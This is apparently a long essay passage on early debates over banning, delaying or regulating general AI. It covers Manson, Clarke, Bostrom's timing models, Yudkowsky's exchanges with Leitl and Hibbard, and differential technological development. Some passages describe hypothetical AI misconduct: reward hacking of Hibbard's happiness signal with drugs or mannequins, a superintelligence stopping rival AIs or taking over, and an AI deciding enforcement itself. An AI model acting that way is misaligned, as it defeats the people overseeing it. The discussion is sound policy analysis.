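The philosopher Neil Manson had attacked a simpler rule in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002). Under this rule, which he called the catastrophe principle, the mere possibility that an activity will lead to catastrophe is enough to require precautions against it. Manson compared the principle with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief risks eternal damnation. A standard reply to the wager is that there might be a God who punishes people for believing out of prudence. Similarly, any precaution might itself lead to a catastrophe.

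A ban on general AI, for example, might leave people without the only tool that could have stopped a plague fifty years later. The catastrophe principle would then forbid both the research and the ban. Manson's charge of paralysis applies to every option because it requires only a catastrophic scenario that nobody can rule out, whereas Sunstein's relied on side effects that might actually happen, such as arsenic in private wells.

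The usual answer is to exclude far-fetched stories. Jeroen Hopster, a philosopher who works on climate uncertainty, writes that scholars of the precautionary principle all seem to agree that the harm must be a realistic possibility. Boyer-Kassem, in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent*, discusses a version that requires "a scientifically plausible mechanism" leading from the activity to the catastrophe. This requirement excludes threats such as vengeful gods, but it also makes the rule less useful against AI, because people who worried about AI in 2002 could describe plausible mechanisms for catastrophe whether or not AI was built. A badly programmed machine might kill everyone, and so might a war fought with nanotechnology that a well-programmed machine could have prevented.

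The Australian philosopher Steve Clarke applied these arguments to fears like Bill Joy's in *Future Technologies, Dystopic Futures and the Precautionary Principle* (2005). He argued that any version of the precautionary principle strong enough to justify major restrictions on AI, nanotechnology or genetic engineering gives contradictory advice, because the restrictions might end in catastrophe too. Joy, for example, wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale, and a government able to carry them out might become a permanent tyranny. Weaker versions of the principle avoid the contradiction but do not support major restrictions.

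Clarke's dilemma is strongest when the evidence for the two catastrophes is about equally weak. If researchers had good evidence that a technology could kill everyone, and a ban could lead to disaster only through an unlikely chain of events, a strong precautionary principle with a minimum standard of evidence would support the ban without contradicting itself. In 2005, Richard Smalley still denied that assemblers were possible, and there was no agreed design for general AI, so neither side had evidence that good. Clarke's argument therefore works against bans that rest on the precautionary principle alone, but leaves open whether better evidence could justify one.

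### The price of a delay

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, attributed far greater losses to delay than More ever did. Stars are burning energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support people. Bostrom estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers built around the stars could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives a second.

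Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian who wants to create as many worthwhile lives as possible should care much more about safety than about faster technology, even though speed might seem more urgent. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can speed up or slow down progress by years or decades at most. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

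The paper does not show the working, but it is easy to reconstruct. Let *T* be the number of years for which people could use the galaxies, *P* the probability that humanity survives to settle them, and *d* the length of a delay that raises this probability by one percentage point. If every year is worth the same, the delay pays as long as

(*P* + 0.01)(*T* − *d*) > *PT*, or *d* < 0.01*T* ÷ (*P* + 0.01).

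Since *P* + 0.01 cannot exceed 1, the limit is at least 0.01*T*. For a future of one billion years, the limit is at least 10 million years, and about 13 million if *P* is 75%.

This assumes that waiting is safe. If other dangers, such as nuclear war, have a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, a ten-year delay adds about one percentage point of risk and cancels the benefit. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares these dangers with the single large risk of launching a superintelligent machine. In the model, people should wait as long as the chance of a safe launch rises by a larger percentage each year than the background risk reduces their chance of surviving. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

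*Astronomical Waste* therefore supports delay only in some cases. It shows how much delay a given reduction in risk would justify, but people still have to find out whether the delay would reduce the risk. It does undermine one of More's arguments, because losing ten trillion potential lives for each second of delay is a small loss compared with losing all of them.

### If only people now alive count

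Bostrom's conclusion depends on counting people who do not yet exist. Some philosophers hold a person-affecting view, on which an action is good or bad only for people who exist now or will exist anyway. On this view, extinction is bad because it cuts lives short, and the future generations it prevents do not count as a loss. In 2003 Bostrom put the loss at about 40 years for each of six billion people, so reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth as much as saving 60 million people from dying 40 years early. He thought extinction would then be a very large disaster, but comparable to poverty, hunger and disease.

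The calculation changes if some people alive today might live long enough to share in that distant future. Given how often technological forecasts fail, Bostrom thought it unwise to put the chance below about 1%. Extinction would deprive those people of an enormous amount, but so would dying of old age before that future arrives. Someone who counts only existing people must therefore balance safety against speed, and in 2003 Bostrom did not say where the balance lay.

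Bostrom returned to the question more than twenty years later in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which responded to calls to halt advanced AI, including Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He answered that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since about 170,000 people already die every day. He compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

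The simplest model assumes that people have an average of 40 years left. A successful superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means any risk below about 97%. Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, described the paper more mildly. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, wrote that superintelligence would be worth pursuing even with a "non-zero chance" of killing the species. If the gain were only 20 years, for a total of 60, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%, so the result owes a great deal to the cure for ageing.

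The choice is usually between launching now and launching later, after more work on safety. In Bostrom's next model, this work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best waiting times, some of which appear below.

| Share of risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
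| 10% | Launch at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Bostrom's formula implies that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*).

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If that work removes 10% of the risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the model sets the launch for when the risk has fallen to 18.6%. Waiting another six months would reduce the risk by roughly one more percentage point, but slightly more than 1% of people in the model would die in the meantime, so further delay gains nothing. By the standard of *Astronomical Waste*, the same percentage point would justify a delay of millions of years.

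The model probably overstates the harm of waiting. A constant death rate of one in 40 implies about 200 million deaths a year in a population of eight billion. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the population. The actual rate is lower than the model's because most people are still far from old age. Using the 0.8% rate in the formula would put the launch at a risk of about 6% instead of 18.6%. The true answer lies between the two, since the death rate among people alive today will rise as they grow older.

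Other assumptions can make the best launch date earlier or later. With an initial risk of 50% and 10% of it removed each year, the best wait is 9.4 years. It rises to 11.3 years if people value each future year 3% less than the one before, and falls to 6.7 years if life after the launch is also twice as good. Old, sick and poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time left to wait.

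Bostrom thought safety research would progress fastest once people had a finished system to study. He therefore recommended moving quickly until general AI is possible and then pausing before full use, often for a few months or years. He preferred that a leading developer use its own lead to pause, since the pause would end when a competitor caught up. A government moratorium or international ban could last longer, but he feared it would push the work into secret or military programmes, create a powerful system of control, or turn into permanent relinquishment. The paper does not estimate how likely these outcomes are, and Bostrom wrote that his analysis did not by itself support any particular policy.

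The main objection in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* was that people now alive care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. Many want their children to flourish and humanity to continue, and the calculation of life-years leaves most of this out. Another reader pointed out that a failed launch might be worse than death, such as if a few people used the machines to rule everyone else forever. If failure meant 1,400 years as bad as the years after a success would be good, the highest acceptable risk in the simplest model would fall from 97% to about 49%.

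Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but thought it worth finding out what it implies because it might be one part of a more plausible view. He had planned to analyse the timing from the perspective of future generations too, but left that for a later paper that he said might never appear. He also agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify waiting longer. He suggested that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch in 50 years, because most people alive today could expect to see it.

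## The Singularity Institute's case against banning or regulating AI

The policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) marks regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign and "selective support", which means speeding up the technology one prefers, with a plus. Eliezer Yudkowsky agreed with Bill Joy that AI could wipe out humanity, but he opposed stopping it because he thought the attempt would fail and make the danger worse. He also denied that people had enough control to schedule the launch of a superintelligent machine, which Bostrom's models of 2026 treat as possible.

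### No "we" to give it up

Joy had written that "we" must relinquish these technologies. Yudkowsky answered that there was no "we" that could do so. If humanity were united enough to decide against AI, he argued, it could more easily end world hunger or turn every country into a liberal democracy. At most, he thought, the United States and most other governments might adopt an official policy against AI, while the remaining countries and anyone willing to break the law would keep developing it.

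Yudkowsky distinguished technologies by what a ban on them has to achieve. Opponents of cloning or genetically modified food succeed if they keep it rare, since a few secret and expensive clinics would not change society much. He found that at least "vaguely plausible". But he called AI and nanotechnology "catalytic", and a ban on a catalytic technology fails if anyone develops it.

This is a strong objection to permanent relinquishment but a weaker one to a moratorium, which can be temporary. Yudkowsky did describe the tradeoff in a delay. The technology would arrive a few years later, but a state or faction that ignored the ban would have it first. Whether that is a bad trade depends on what happens during those years and on who would otherwise have developed the technology first.

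### What happens while people wait

Yudkowsky expected computers to keep improving whether or not AI research did. He relied on Moore's Law, the trend in which the power of a chip doubled every couple of years. In March 2001 a single chip performed about a billion operations a second, and IBM had announced plans for a machine a million times as fast by 2005.

Yudkowsky pictured the intelligence that researchers need to build an AI as a line on a graph, far above human ability but slowly falling as computers improve. Below the line is a row of peaks, one for each of the best AI projects. When the line touches the tallest peak, that project succeeds. If the leading projects have stopped work, the line keeps falling until it reaches a lower peak. Yudkowsky expected AI to come within reach of countries that ignored a ban, then of smaller groups, then of "a lone hacker in a basement", and finally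 of people who weren't trying to build it.

He thought faster computers would not make it any easier to ensure that an AI was Friendly, because that depended on understanding, not processing power. The longer people waited, the easier it would become to build an AI without knowing how to make it safe. He concluded that the best time to build a Friendly AI was shortly after computers first made it possible.

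Another problem was that a large surplus of computing power would let programmers use directed evolution, in which a computer generates many variants of a program and keeps those that perform best, without anyone having to understand the result. Yudkowsky thought Friendliness would be harder to achieve this way and would take up most of the programmers' effort, so a project that skipped it would finish first. In those conditions, humanity might survive a race between ten leading projects, "but not a hundred".

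The argument assumes that people learn little about safety during the delay. Yudkowsky wrote that delaying research on Friendly AI would not make the problem easier. That is surely right, but a moratorium could stop people from building powerful systems while letting them work on the theory. He expected his own theory to improve "with time and experience". The case for delay depends on whether the theory would improve faster than the line fell, and he estimated neither speed.

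Governments could also try to slow down computing. Yudkowsky replied that anyone who claimed they could turn the whole world away from computing should first get it to give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses.

### Who would be left in the lead

Yudkowsky thought the most advanced AI project would be more likely to belong to a fringe group or a rogue state that cared little about Friendliness if a government outlawed AI research or if researchers' colleagues came to regard it as irresponsible. He thought a ban would also drive projects out of public view and stop academics from spreading the theory of Friendly AI. He expected some of this harm even from a campaign that failed to change the law, because people who had learned to think of AI as evil would be less willing to hear how to make it good.

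Without a ban, he thought careful projects could compete. He predicted, from his own untested theory, that making an AI Friendly would take at most about a tenth of the programming time spent on the rest of the machine, so differences in funding and talent would matter more. If safety took much more work than that, careless projects would have an advantage even in a legal race, and careful projects would lose less from a ban. His argument also leaves out the drawbacks of working in secret, which Bill Hibbard raised two years later.

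Yudkowsky also wanted AI early because a Friendly AI could help people manage nanotechnology, for example by working on defences and refusing to design weapons. Safe nanotechnology, he argued, would do less to make AI safe. He believed AI was the safer of the two but called this "logically beside the point", because his argument depended on how much success with one would reduce the danger from the other. The argument supports hurrying only if the AI is likely to be Friendly.

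### What regulators would enforce

Yudkowsky did not want Congress to legislate even his own design. Almost every proposal he had heard was for some unbreakable restraint, like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. He thought such proposals treated the AI as an opponent with a natural desire to dominate people. In his view, once an AI stops wanting to be Friendly, its designers have already lost. He expected lawmakers to prohibit some features he considered essential, such as an AI's ability to examine and correct its own goals, because they would mistake these features for loopholes.

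Inspectors would have trouble enforcing even a correct theory. The Foresight Institute's guidelines on nanotechnology recommend that a self-copying device encrypt its own blueprint, so that any copying error scrambles it. An inspector can check for this fairly easily, but nobody could check whether the programmers of an AI had been honest with themselves about the values they were teaching it. Yudkowsky compared the problem to a law requiring modular code, meaning code divided into clean, separate parts. Programmers who understand the idea already try to write that way, and the law could only make the others write code that looks modular.

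Yudkowsky preferred to rely on talent. He expected the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, who would also be the most likely to solve the problem of Friendliness. He thought a review board would help only if there were so many leading projects that at least one was less competent than the board, and even then the harm from interfering with all the others might outweigh the benefit. He thought informal pressure from people free to judge a project for themselves would work better than formal requirements.

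Yudkowsky's point about inspection is a good reason not to legislate on how an AI should think. It does not apply to limits on hardware, mandatory registration, or a rule that developers pay for damage, because officials could enforce those without a theory of Friendliness. The argument from talent is weaker. People who are good at building AI may not care about safety, and by Yudkowsky's own account, the talent needed to build it falls over time.

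Selective support has the practical advantage of not requiring a majority. A ban achieves little until enough governments join, while each new donor or researcher helps the favoured project a little. Yudkowsky presented this as the Singularity Institute's own strategy. The institute had started a Friendly AI project and was trying to persuade other projects to adopt its ideas. He wrote that supporting the institute was one of the most effective things a reader could do, so he had an interest in the conclusion.

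### The arithmetic of holding back

Yudkowsky had quantified the argument in April 2001, in an e-mail exchange with Eugene Leitl, who wrote from a university address in Munich. Leitl expected evolutionary pressure to give AIs agendas of their own. He did not much care what they would want, and was worried if they were also powerful and growing exponentially. He asked whether people who wanted to build them habitually let their children play football on a minefield. He thought Joy was right about the danger but asked for less than relinquishment: "just hold the horses until we're ready".

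Yudkowsky replied that nobody could eliminate existential risk, so the aim should be to make it as small as possible. People who cannot tolerate any such risk will choose badly. He asked Leitl to imagine that restraint has a 1% chance of removing the danger altogether and a 99% chance of leading to a 60% risk, because rogue factions build AI or nanotechnology in secret. Going ahead openly carries a 20% risk. The total risk under restraint is

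0.01 × 0% + 0.99 × 60% = 59.4%,

almost three times the risk of going ahead. According to Yudkowsky, Joy would still choose restraint, because he treated a 60% risk and a 20% risk as the same total disaster. The policy chapter, published that June, makes the same point with a 5% chance of escaping all risk and a 95% chance of a 90% risk. That comes to 85.5%, again compared with 20%.

The sums are correct, but the figures are illustrations, and other figures give other answers. Let *s* be the chance that restraint succeeds and removes the risk, *f* the risk if restraint fails, and *g* the risk of going ahead. Restraint is the safer choice when

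(1 − *s*) × *f* < *g*, or *s* > 1 − *g* ÷ *f*.

With Yudkowsky's 20% and 60%, restraint is safer once its chance of success exceeds two thirds. At 70%, the total risk is 0.3 × 60% = 18%. If going ahead also carries a 60% risk, restraint is safer at any chance of success, even 1%, because a failed attempt leaves people no worse off than not trying. Yudkowsky's much later call for a halt follows from this formula if one thinks the risk of going ahead is very high.

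The table gives the chance of success that restraint needs for some other combinations.

| Risk of going ahead | If failure leads to a 30% risk | If failure leads to a 60% risk | If failure leads to a 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Over 33% | Over 67% | Over 78% |
| 40% | None | Over 33% | Over 56% |
| 60% | None | Any chance above zero | Over 33% |

Leitl had asked for a delay, which would probably not remove the risk entirely. If a successful delay leaves a risk *r*, attempting one reduces the overall risk only if its chance of success is above (*f* − *g*) ÷ (*f* − *r*). On Yudkowsky's figures, a delay that cut the risk from 20% to 10% would need more than an 80% chance of success. But if a failed delay would raise the risk only to 25%, a one-in-three chance is enough. The case against restraint therefore depends at least as much on how bad a failed attempt would be as on how likely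 it is to fail.

Leitl had asked whether waiting was too much to ask. Yudkowsky said that it was, unless Leitl explained why slowing down would reduce the risk in as much detail as Yudkowsky had explained why it would increase it. This put the burden of proof on the person who wanted restraint. The request was reasonable, but Yudkowsky's own explanation was incomplete, because he had described how a ban might favour careless developers without giving any reason to think that this would triple the danger.

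### Hibbard's draft regulation

Bill Hibbard objected in May 2003 that the Singularity Institute trusted too much in the good intentions of individuals. Bright researchers might make the discoveries, but Hibbard expected the most powerful AIs to run on $5 billion computers, not on the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks. He predicted that the companies and governments that owned the big computers would build their own goals into the AIs, such as profit or military power. He thought only a broad public movement could get governments to require that AIs protect everyone's interests.

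Yudkowsky replied that Hibbard had a different kind of machine in mind. Ordinary politics might handle AIs that were just powerful tools, improved at about the same rate everywhere, and had moral rules that an official could read and check. Yudkowsky was worried about an AI that would rewrite itself and become superintelligent very quickly. He thought anyone who tried to give such a machine a goal like profit would probably misunderstand the problem so badly that they would destroy the world by accident. He wrote "No way. Not a chance" about forcing an unwilling developer to build a Friendly AI.

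He also admitted that he could not write any guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers already understood enough to have written the guidelines themselves, and he called his own theory "confessedly incomplete". That is a good reason for Congress not to choose a design, but it also makes the 20% risk of going ahead look optimistic, since nobody then knew how to build a Friendly AI.

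Ben Goertzel suggested that the disagreement was really about speed. Hibbard agreed that speed mattered. He thought the first intelligent machines might be decades away, and that years or decades more would pass before intelligence increased explosively, so the public would have time to react. He considered prohibition technically impossible because it would mean stopping technological progress all over the world. He thought leaving AI unregulated would almost certainly end badly, which left regulation, but he believed regulation would be counterproductive until some project achieved a breakthrough. Hibbard and Yudkowsky therefore agreed that Joy's proposal would not work, and neither wanted to regulate the AI research being done in 2003.

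Yudkowsky then challenged Hibbard to name "one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable", that Hibbard believed would improve the chances of a safe outcome if a government tried to enforce it. Yudkowsky said that no supporter of AI regulation had yet managed this. Hibbard answered within three days, warning that he had no practical experience of politics or law enforcement and that professionals would need to refine his ideas.

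Under Hibbard's draft, any machine that could learn and perform more than a set number of operations a second would have to start with "human happiness" as its only goal. Experts in human behaviour would train a program to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and the machine would learn to do whatever produced it. He guessed that the threshold should be about 10¹⁵ operations a second, 25 times the speed of the large computing facility he gave as an example of where AI would probably first appear. Most weather models would be exempt because they do not learn, and other harmless programs could apply for exemptions.

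He proposed several ways to enforce the rule:

- Manufacturers would build a control into every chip above about a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of the threshold. The chips would stop working if someone combined enough of them on a single problem without an inspection certificate. Alternatively, only inspected computing centres could buy such chips.
- Under the strict version, only a government project, modelled on the one that built the atomic bomb, could develop learning machines above the threshold. Under the milder version, private projects could get licences but would have inspectors in their design teams, and the designers would bear the burden of proving that they complied.
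- The police would look for illegal projects through their use of computers and expert staff, and would recruit informers. Hibbard expected members of outlaw projects to take bribes and to report one another after quarrels.
- Treaties would prohibit military use of these machines, and an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency would coordinate inspections.

Hibbard thought of several ways the plan could fail. A new technology such as quantum computing might let anyone with $100 million build a machine a million billion times faster than the threshold. Goertzel's project, Novamente, might need only 10¹¹ operations a second to reach human-level intelligence, so a single chip at or below the limit for controls might be enough. Or Saddam Hussein might buy a million PlayStation 2 consoles, hire brilliant designers and build an unsafe AI in a remote part of Kazakhstan.

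In his earlier message he had also considered the objection that regulation would slow down law-abiding projects and let outlaws finish first. He answered that outlaws would lose time and resources by hiding, while a government alarmed by intelligent machines could spend enormous sums on building a safe one, since the American defence budget alone was then $400 billion a year. He admitted that countries without regulation were "a disturbing problem" and could only hope that democracies would be richer, more numerous and better at working together by the time it mattered.

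Yudkowsky attacked the goal in the draft, arguing that a machine rewarded for the signs of human happiness could get its reward by giving everyone a euphoric drug, or by making enormous numbers of microscopic mannequins with the right expressions. It would appear to work until it became powerful enough to replace people, which he called "A nice, invisible, silent kill." Hibbard replied that an intelligent machine would use a model of the world to predict the long-term effects of its actions. That is a weak defence, because such a machine might correctly predict that mannequins would bring it more reward than people would. Hibbard later changed the design, and by 2006 he was recommending a system in which people's expressions of agreement would help to teach the machine what counts as happiness.

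The draft bears out Yudkowsky's prediction that a regulator would choose an unworkable design. But most of Hibbard's enforcement measures did not depend on that design. The threshold, the chip controls and the inspectors could have enforced a better rule, or a temporary ban on all large learning machines. Hibbard had ruled out prohibition as technically impossible, although the strict version of his proposal would have prohibited everyone except the government from building such machines. He could answer that regulation has to work only until the safe project succeeds, while a ban with no such project has to work indefinitely.

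Three years later, in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hibbard (2006) put the question of enforcement to the institute. He asked whether the institute meant to build AI before anyone else and have that AI take over the world before governments could react, and if not, how anyone would enforce a Friendly design without governments. It was a fair question, because a safe project in California does not by itself stop an unsafe one elsewhere.

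### Majorities and first movers

Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) came close to answering Hibbard. It sorts plans for reducing a risk by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even a small group refuses. A majoritarian strategy needs most people in some large group, such as a legislature or the United Nations. A local strategy needs only enough talent, will and money for a particular task. Yudkowsky thought that halting a technology usually required unanimity, and he considered unanimous strategies unworkable. Slowing one down was majoritarian, which he thought was difficult but sometimes possible for people who could work on it for decades. Raising $100 million for a project was also hard, but vastly easier than changing world politics.

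Yudkowsky now allowed that laws might help in some circumstances. If the first general AI could not do catastrophic damage by itself, and a majority of Friendly AIs could protect people from a few hostile ones, it would be enough for most developers to behave well. A legislature could require them to publish their plans for making their AIs Friendly, or punish those whose machines caused harm. Some would still make mistakes, but humanity would survive them. He had not considered this kind of regulation in 2001, when he mostly discussed laws telling developers how to design their machines.

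He thought these conditions were unlikely to hold, because he expected AI to improve in sudden jumps. He compared AI progress to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built under a Chicago sports stand in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. In a reactor, each atom that splits can cause others to split. If it causes fewer than one other split on average, the reaction dies out, and above one, it grows. Fermi's reactor reached an average of 1.0006, and its radiation doubled every two minutes. The physicists had added the layers slowly and steadily, but the reactor's behaviour changed abruptly when the average passed one.

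In the same way, an AI might improve slowly for years while each improvement led on average to slightly less than one more, and then improve rapidly once the average passed one. Whoever built the first AI to cross that threshold might decide the future, because that AI could stop every later AI or wipe out humanity before anyone, including a legislature, could react. Yudkowsky concluded that "the first AI must be Friendly", and that a small group could in principle achieve this. If the rapid improvement did not happen, people could switch to making most AIs Friendly, and the extra safety work would not have been wasted.

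This comes close to answering yes to both parts of Hibbard's question. The institute hoped that the first AI would be Friendly, and that AI would do the enforcing. In 2001 Yudkowsky already thought it likely that a Friendly AI would become something like an operating system for the whole solar system and would step in when anyone tried to create a dangerous rival, though he wrote that the AI, not its programmers, should decide this. The plan avoids the difficulty of getting governments to agree, but it requires someone to solve Friendliness on the first attempt, before any careless competitor finishes. Yudkowsky called this an extremely difficult technical challenge.

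He took a milder position on controlling supercomputers than he had on regulation in 2001. He would not argue for controls, because "yesterday's supercomputer is tomorrow's laptop" and AI researchers would fight them. But he would not make much effort to oppose them either, since he did not expect the builders of a Friendly AI to need the largest machines. He doubted that controls could work in the long run because, unlike enriched uranium, which inspectors can look for, the raw material of AI was already in people's watches, telephones and dishwashers, and only knowledge was missing.

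Hibbard had assumed the opposite, that AI would first appear in large facilities the authorities could find. If he was right, his comparison with nuclear inspections was reasonable, at least for the first few machines, but if a clever enough program could run on a home computer, inspections would miss it. Neither man could settle this before somebody knew how to build general AI.

Yudkowsky's view of computing power had also changed. In 2001 he argued against slowing down computers relative to other technologies, because he wanted AI to arrive before nanotechnology. In 2008 he thought anything that increased computing power was harmful on balance, because it made AI easier to build and did nothing to make it Friendly. He joked that every eighteen months "the minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world drops by one point". By that reasoning, a workable limit on computing power would have been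 desirable, and his objection was now that a limit would be hard to achieve and would not last.

### The institute's paper of 2010

Two years later, the Singularity Institute gave the subject only a few sentences in a short introduction to its work, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) mentioned that Joy and others had suggested regulating and restricting such technologies around the world. They replied that a well-designed AI could end diseases and prevent nuclear war, benefits as enormous as the dangers. They added that governments would find a restrictive treaty "difficult to enforce" because of those benefits and the advantage AI would give over competitors.

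The table shows how the premises of 2001 fared in the two later texts.

| Premise in 2001 | Yudkowsky's chapter, 2008 | Institute's paper, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| No "we" exists that could give up AI | Halting needs an impossible unanimity; slowing down is difficult | A restrictive treaty would be difficult to enforce |
| Growing computing power brings AI within reach of more people | Kept, and now a reason to regard faster computers as harmful | New software is the main obstacle, but spare hardware could make the jump in intelligence more sudden |
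| A ban gives the lead to careless developers | Mentioned as the standard reply to limits on computers | A race might reward careless developers, so international cooperation is worth studying |
| Friendly AI would reduce other dangers | Kept | Kept |
| Regulators would enforce unworkable designs | Some laws could help if AI improves slowly | Not used against a treaty |

The change in the third row matters most for policy. In 2001 Yudkowsky used the danger from careless developers as an argument against a ban. In 2010 he and his colleagues worried that an arms race "might be won by the competitor most willing" to give up safety for speed, and they wanted to encourage research on ways to avoid such a race. A race can happen without any ban, so the danger from careless developers can also be an argument for an agreement between governments.

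They also no longer presented the institute as the likely builder of the first AI. They called it too small to do all the necessary research and hoped to get others started on Friendly AI, human brain simulation, models of how AI might develop, and better institutions for dealing with risk.

"Difficult to enforce" is a much weaker claim than the 1% chance of success in the exchange with Leitl. Suppose a treaty had a 30% chance of working. With the 2001 figures, signing it would still be a mistake, because the total risk would be 0.7 × 60% = 42%, compared with 20% for going ahead. But if a failed treaty raised the risk only to 25%, the total would be 17.5%, and signing would be safer. The 2010 paper did not estimate how likely such a treaty was to fail or how much failure would raise the risk.

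## Choosing the order of technologies instead of stopping them

Nick Bostrom agreed with Yudkowsky that dangerous technologies are hard to ban, but in 2002 he proposed that governments influence the order in which technologies arrive, so that a defence exists before the weapon it has to stop. Like Bostrom, Ray Kurzweil and Ben Goertzel accepted that AI might destroy humanity and looked for something between a general ban and no restraint.

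### Why Bostrom did not rely on bans

Bostrom argued that it is probably impossible to prevent the development of a technology that is feasible and could make a lot of money. The world has many independent powers, and nobody can watch them all. Cheating on a ban is hardest to detect when the technology needs neither rare materials nor large factories. He thought it would be "exceedingly difficult" to make a ban on such a technology watertight.

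Treaties can also fail because every country benefits when existential risk falls, even those that did nothing to reduce it, so a government can hold out for payment before it signs. Bostrom thought this bargaining might make it impossible to pay every irresponsible country to join, even if all of them would be better off under the treaty. If most countries outlawed a destructive form of nanotechnology but a few kept developing it, the majority might be little safer.

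When a single breach could be fatal, as with self-copying nanobots, a ban has to hold perfectly for as long as the danger lasts. A short restriction is much more likely to hold than a permanent one. For illustration, a ban with a 2% chance of failing each year has a 90% chance of lasting five years, 36% of lasting fifty, and 13% of lasting a century.

Bostrom defined differential technological development as trying to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. Under this approach, restrictions need to hold only until a defence is ready. In biotechnology, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors as early as possible, and biological weapons as late as possible. He considered a development neutral if it helps attackers and defenders equally, unless a responsible country makes it, because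 it then extends that country's lead over its potential enemies. He did not explain who would decide which countries are responsible, and each side in an arms race is likely to consider itself the responsible one.

Bostrom also wanted people to develop surveillance vigorously, partly because it would help governments enforce regulations. He admitted that dictators could abuse it and hoped that citizens would be able to monitor the surveillance agencies in turn. But he had argued that people would evade bans partly because surveillance was limited. Better surveillance would make bans easier to enforce and so weaken his argument against them.

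### Force as a last resort

Bostrom's programme included severe measures, such as using force in his example of the first assembler. He believed that a country that went ahead without adequate regulation would be committing an act of aggression, even if it had attacked nobody. He thought it would put the rest of the world at greater risk than if it fired several nuclear missiles in random directions.

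He said the attack should be no larger than necessary, and that the attackers might owe compensation to the country's people, most of whom would bear little blame for their leaders' decision. He wanted democracies to discuss the possibility in advance, since waiting for a demonstration of the danger might be fatal. For physics experiments that might destroy the Earth, he suggested only a public watchdog that could commission reviews beforehand.

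The assembler example is in effect a moratorium backed by the threat of war. It is persuasive because Bostrom stipulates that dangerous replicators are much easier to build than a defence, and that everyone can predict this. Real governments would have to judge both points from incomplete evidence, and a mistaken government would start a war to prevent a danger that did not exist.

### Superintelligence before nanotechnology

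Bostrom wanted some technologies early, including superintelligence, meaning a mind far better than the best human minds in practically every field. It could advise on policy and shorten the dangerous period between the first nanoreplicators and a reliable defence against them. He allowed that some people might want nanotechnology first if they preferred to reach superintelligence through uploading, which means scanning a human brain and running it on a computer. Nanotechnology would make uploading much easier.

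The following year, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) asked whether to delay or accelerate superintelligence. He described several ways it could go wrong. Its creators might build it to serve only themselves. Well-meaning programmers might make a mistake in its goals that could lead it to turn the Earth and parts of space into paperclip factories. Or it might create a world that people today would approve of but that had permanently lost something essential to a good life.

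He nevertheless argued for speed. If superintelligence is feasible, somebody will probably build it eventually, so people will have to face that risk anyway. If superintelligence came first, it might remove the danger from nanotechnology, whereas if nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive both. He concluded that the safest course was probably to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He wanted to hurry for the sake of safety, and "Astronomical Waste", his paper from the same year, argues that safety matters far more than speed.

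The argument assumes that superintelligence would be equally dangerous whenever it came. Let *n* be the chance that nanotechnology destroys humanity if it comes first, *a* the risk from building superintelligence now, and *b* the risk from building it later. If a successful superintelligence removes the danger from nanotechnology completely, humanity's chance of survival is 1 − *a* with superintelligence first and (1 − *n*)(1 − *b*) with nanotechnology first. Nanotechnology first is therefore safer only when

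*b* < (*a* − *n*) ÷ (1 − *n*).

If nanotechnology carries a 10% risk and superintelligence a 30% risk in either order, developing superintelligence first gives a 70% chance of survival, compared with 63% for developing nanotechnology first. But if the extra years reduced the risk from superintelligence to 20%, developing nanotechnology first would give 72%. On these figures, waiting is worthwhile only if that risk falls below about 22%. If nanotechnology is at least as dangerous as superintelligence, no amount of safety work during the wait would make waiting safer.

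Bostrom did not discuss whether the risk would fall with time, though "great care" presumably takes time. He also compared only two orders. In his 2002 emergency plan, he assumed that a coalition could hold back the spread of assemblers for a while. If it could, people might delay both technologies and use the time to make superintelligence safer.

Bostrom later moved towards restriction. In *Superintelligence*, an article about Bostrom's book of the same name, Goertzel (2015) reported that Bostrom argued governments should regulate advanced AI heavily and perhaps restrict it to a small set of approved researchers.

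### What Kurzweil would give up

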